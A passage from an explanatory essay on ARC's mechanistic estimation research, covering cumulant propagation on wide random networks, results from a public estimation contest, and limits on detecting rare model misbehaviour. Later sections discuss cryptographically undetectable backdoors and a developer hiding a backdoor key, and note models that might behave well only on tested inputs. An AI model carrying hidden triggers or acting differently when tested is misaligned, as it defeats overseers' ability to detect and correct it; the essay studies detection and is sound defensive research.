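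The context prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer, because the estimator needs a different answer for each context and an explanation no longer than the weights can't list them all. ARC also wants the explanation to be short because it hopes to learn the explanation alongside the weights.

For rare events, matching the accuracy of sampling isn't enough. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a billion in every context, and the estimator may take as long as 100,000 runs of the model. The second condition then allows a squared error of about $10^{-5} \times 10^{-9} = 10^{-14}$. An estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of $10^{-18}$, so it easily meets the condition, but it never warns of the misbehavior.

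ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network will far outperform it on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. For some networks and tolerances, though, the estimator may do only slightly better. For example, if a network's average output depends on 1,024 effectively random values and there is time to compute only 512 of them, the estimator and sampling will have errors of similar size.

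### What makes an estimate mechanistic

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is that the estimator must never assume that inputs it hasn't tried resemble those it has. Suppose a rough calculation from the weights suggests that a network with 100-bit inputs outputs 0 on average. The estimator then tries 100 inputs, and the network outputs 1 on all of them. A sampler would conclude that the average is 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer $100/2^{100}$, because it would keep its estimate of 0 for the inputs it hasn't tried. It would change this answer only if it received an explanation of why the network outputs 1. This caution is right for a model that might behave well only on the inputs people test, though it seems perverse for an ordinary network.

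The explanation identifies which of the estimator's assumptions are wrong. Take the circuit ($x_1$ and $x_2$) and ($x_2$ and $x_3$), with random bits as inputs. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so an estimator that treats them as independent gives a probability of 1/16. The correct probability is 1/8 because both brackets use $x_2$, and the explanation only has to include that fact.

False assumptions of independence can cause enormous errors. Gabriel Wu's thesis *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025) estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids by starting with grids whose nine boxes are correct and treating the rows and columns as independent. This gives about 15,000, but the true number is about $7 \times 10^{21}$. The estimate ignores, for example, that if two of the three rows that cross the same boxes are correct, the third must be correct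 too. Accounting for this, and for the same fact about columns, raises the estimate to about $3 \times 10^{19}$.

An explanation can also identify which inputs to test. If only the first 10 of 100 input bits affect the output, the estimator can run the network on all 1,024 combinations of those bits. A mechanistic method may therefore run the network, as long as there is a reason for every conclusion about untested inputs.

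The basic principle doesn't provide a way to find the explanation. ARC therefore has a stronger version, which it calls "train and explain". For every training algorithm $T$, there should be an explaining algorithm $E$ that takes at most a constant factor more time. Both receive the same random seed $s$, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data. $E$ uses it to produce an explanation of the weights that $T$ produces. In effect, $E$ follows the training and records each piece of structure as it appears. If $E$ takes as long as $T$, running both takes twice the computation of training alone.

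### Cumulant propagation

ARC has a working estimator for one simple case, networks with random weights, which have no structure to explain. The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron in one layer feeds into every neuron in the next, and their inputs are Gaussian. The method, cumulant propagation, calculates the distribution of activations in each layer from the distribution in the previous layer.

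Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

Each layer takes two steps. The first, computing the weighted sums, is straightforward. If the values entering a layer have means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then after multiplication by the weight matrix $W$, they have means $W\mu$ and covariance matrix $W\Sigma W^\top$. The second step, ReLU, is harder because it changes the shape of the distribution. The simplest version of the method treats each sum as a Gaussian variable $Z$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, for which

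$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{ReLU}(Z)] = \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and $\Phi$ is the area under the curve to the left of that point.

The earlier two-neuron network, $f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4)$, shows how this works when $x$ is standard normal. The first neuron's sum has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, so its average output is $0.691 + 2 \times 0.352 \approx 1.396$. The second neuron's sum has mean −4 and standard deviation 1, which gives an average output of about 0.000007. The average of $f$ is therefore

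$$3 \times 1.396 - 2 \times 0.000007 \approx 4.187.$$

The second neuron is active only when $x$ exceeds 4, about once in 32,000 inputs. A tester who tried 1,000 inputs would probably not see it fire, but the calculation includes its effect without running the network.

With one hidden layer, this calculation is exact. From the second layer on, the sums are only approximately Gaussian. The approximation is good in a wide random network because each sum has many small terms. Low-order cumulants capture most of the remaining difference from a Gaussian. Tracking cumulants up to order $K$ makes the mean squared error shrink like $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the width. But the number of cumulants grows quickly with $K$, and a layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants.

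### Results on wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proved that estimating a network's average output from its weights can be faster than sampling. One run of a network of width $n$ takes about $n^2$ operations, so sampling needs time $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$ to reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$. Their best algorithm needs $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$, which is faster by a factor of $n$. The theorem covers networks of fixed depth as the width grows, with polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. It also applies only to fairly precise estimates, where sampling would take on the order of $n^2$ runs or more.

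The experiments used ReLU. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the algorithms beat sampling over a range of computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a factor of 1,000. These figures count arithmetic operations, but the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

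To test the algorithm on rare events, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a rule that outputs 1 if a neuron's sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. Random sampling with that much computation does worse than always answering zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error was under 30% even at probabilities of about 1 in 570,000. It remained the best method until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695, but at the smallest probabilities no method did much better than always answering zero.

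This is direct evidence that weights can reveal the rate of an event that sampling would probably never produce. But the event was the upper tail of a smooth, nearly Gaussian distribution, so there were many near misses. The second-best method used random runs to measure the mean, variance and third cumulant of the neuron's sum, then extrapolated to the tail. Random runs would give no such information about a trigger that requires an exact match, and the experiment doesn't show that cumulant propagation could find one.

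ARC eventually wants to train models on such estimates. Ordinary training may never sample a very rare disaster, so the model may never learn to avoid it. Training on an estimate that includes the disaster's probability would penalise the model even if the disaster was never sampled. In a small trial, Wu and colleagues used this method to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

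### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The advantage over sampling shrinks in deeper networks. Wu and colleagues found that in networks with eight hidden layers, their method began to do worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. They conjecture that the method's mean squared error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. A sampler's error doesn't increase with depth, but if their method's error grows at that rate, doubling the depth multiplies it by eight when $K = 3$.

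ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd organised a public contest in 2026 to find better algorithms. Contestants received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer within a fixed computing budget. They could use any method, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

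In Phase 1, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The Phase 1 networks had 256 neurons per layer, as in the warm-up round, but 32 layers instead of 8 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). For Phase 2, the organisers used networks with 1,024 neurons per layer and 16 layers to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Entries closed on 17 October 2026.

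*A technique census of Phase 1*, by the contestant jamesrahenry, surveys the published Phase 1 entries. The gain from tracking third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32 layers. An August 2026 update describes a new mechanistic estimator that had 77% less error than the third-order method. Its error was still about eight times that of a method that runs the network on a carefully spread set of inputs. Most contestants published nothing, so the survey may have missed better ideas.

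For deep random networks, the weights have so far been most useful as an aid to sampling. Many of the strong entries that ran the network also read its weights. One team identified neurons that are almost always on or off with a quick calculation, then used its samples on the rest. Another calculated the average activations in the ninth layer and used them to correct the sampled result, which reduced the error by about 18%. In Phase 2, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) combined 75% of an estimate based on means and covariances with 25% of a sampled estimate, and its error was about 25% lower than its baseline's.

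### Why trained networks are harder

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the low-order cumulants matter most, but training can make particular high-order ones important. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are random bits, and $c$ is 1 exactly when $a$ and $b$ are equal. Any two of the three bits are independent, so an estimate based only on means and covariances would give a probability of 1/8 that all three are 1. The true probability is 1/4. A trained network could contain a similar relationship among 30 neurons that cannot be detected from any 29 of them, and no estimator could track every combination of 30.

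ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* therefore proposes giving the estimator extra advice about which high-order cumulants to track, and updating that advice after every training step. Handling random networks would be the base case of an induction, and this update would be the inductive step. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder. It has reported partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where training changes only the second layer. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers writes that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of using such structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

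Another problem is that nobody has a formula for the distribution of prompts that people send to a chatbot. The same researcher thinks it is safe to learn this distribution from samples, so only the analysis of the model would have to be mechanistic. Training may have shaped the model to look good to its testers, but nothing has shaped the world's data to fool them, apart from deliberate data poisoning.

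ARC's leading idea is that an explanation should be a compressed description of the network's weights. If the weights have structure that makes the estimator inaccurate, that structure should also allow a shorter description from which a program can quickly rebuild the weights. The estimator would then treat whatever the description doesn't specify as random, much as it treats the weights of an untrained network.

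This approach is hard to apply to a network that computes a one-way function of its own weights. Suppose the early layers ignore the input and compute $y = F(\theta)$, where $F$ is one-way and $y$ controls everything the network does afterwards. The weights $\theta$ may look random even if $y$ has a simple pattern. A short description of $y$ would explain the behaviour, but it would not give a quick way to rebuild $\theta$, because that would require inverting $F$. ARC acknowledges the problem and suggests compressing $y$ instead. An algorithm that searches for explanations would then also have to work out which of the network's many intermediate results to compress.

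### Backdoors that have an explanation nobody can find

The matching sampling principle is consistent with the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable even to someone with the weights, because its basic version requires only that an explanation exists. For the backdoor hidden in random Fourier features, the explanation could be the secret direction, which makes the layers in the weights obvious. For the obfuscated function with one altered answer, it could be the original key and the altered input. Both explanations are short, but under the cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can find them from the weights. Hilton likewise notes that the estimator may need advice that points out the backdoor.

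An estimator can also meet the principle's error bound while missing a backdoor. If the trigger occurs in one random input in $2^{128}$, an estimator can ignore it completely and still be as accurate as any sampler that draws a realistic number of inputs.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate every tiny probability to within, say, a factor of two from the weights alone. Such an algorithm could distinguish a network that always outputs zero from one that outputs something else in a tiny region. By the construction of Stargalla and colleagues, it could then determine whether any Boolean formula has a satisfying assignment, which is an NP-complete problem.

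ARC accepts this limit. *A Mike's-Eye View* calls standard mechanistic analysis hopeless in the worst case if an adversary can obfuscate the finished weights, and gives this as the reason for watching training. If a training procedure inserts a backdoor, an explaining algorithm that receives the same seed can compute the backdoor key and include it in the explanation, which is the same advantage the defender had when watching the attacker build an obfuscated circuit.

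This could help a developer that trains its own models, but it doesn't help the bank, which never saw Snoogle's training run. Snoogle could supply an explanation with the classifier but leave out the key. ARC's version of the principle doesn't require the estimator to be able to check an explanation, so the bank might get a reassuring estimate and be unable to notice the omission.

Under the stronger version of the principle, every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm, but the principle doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. If Snoogle's training program were itself obfuscated, an explaining algorithm with the key built in would exist, but even a bank that watched every step of the training might be unable to write it. For ordinary training by gradient descent, ARC hopes to find a single method that updates the explanation after each step, whatever the network is learning.
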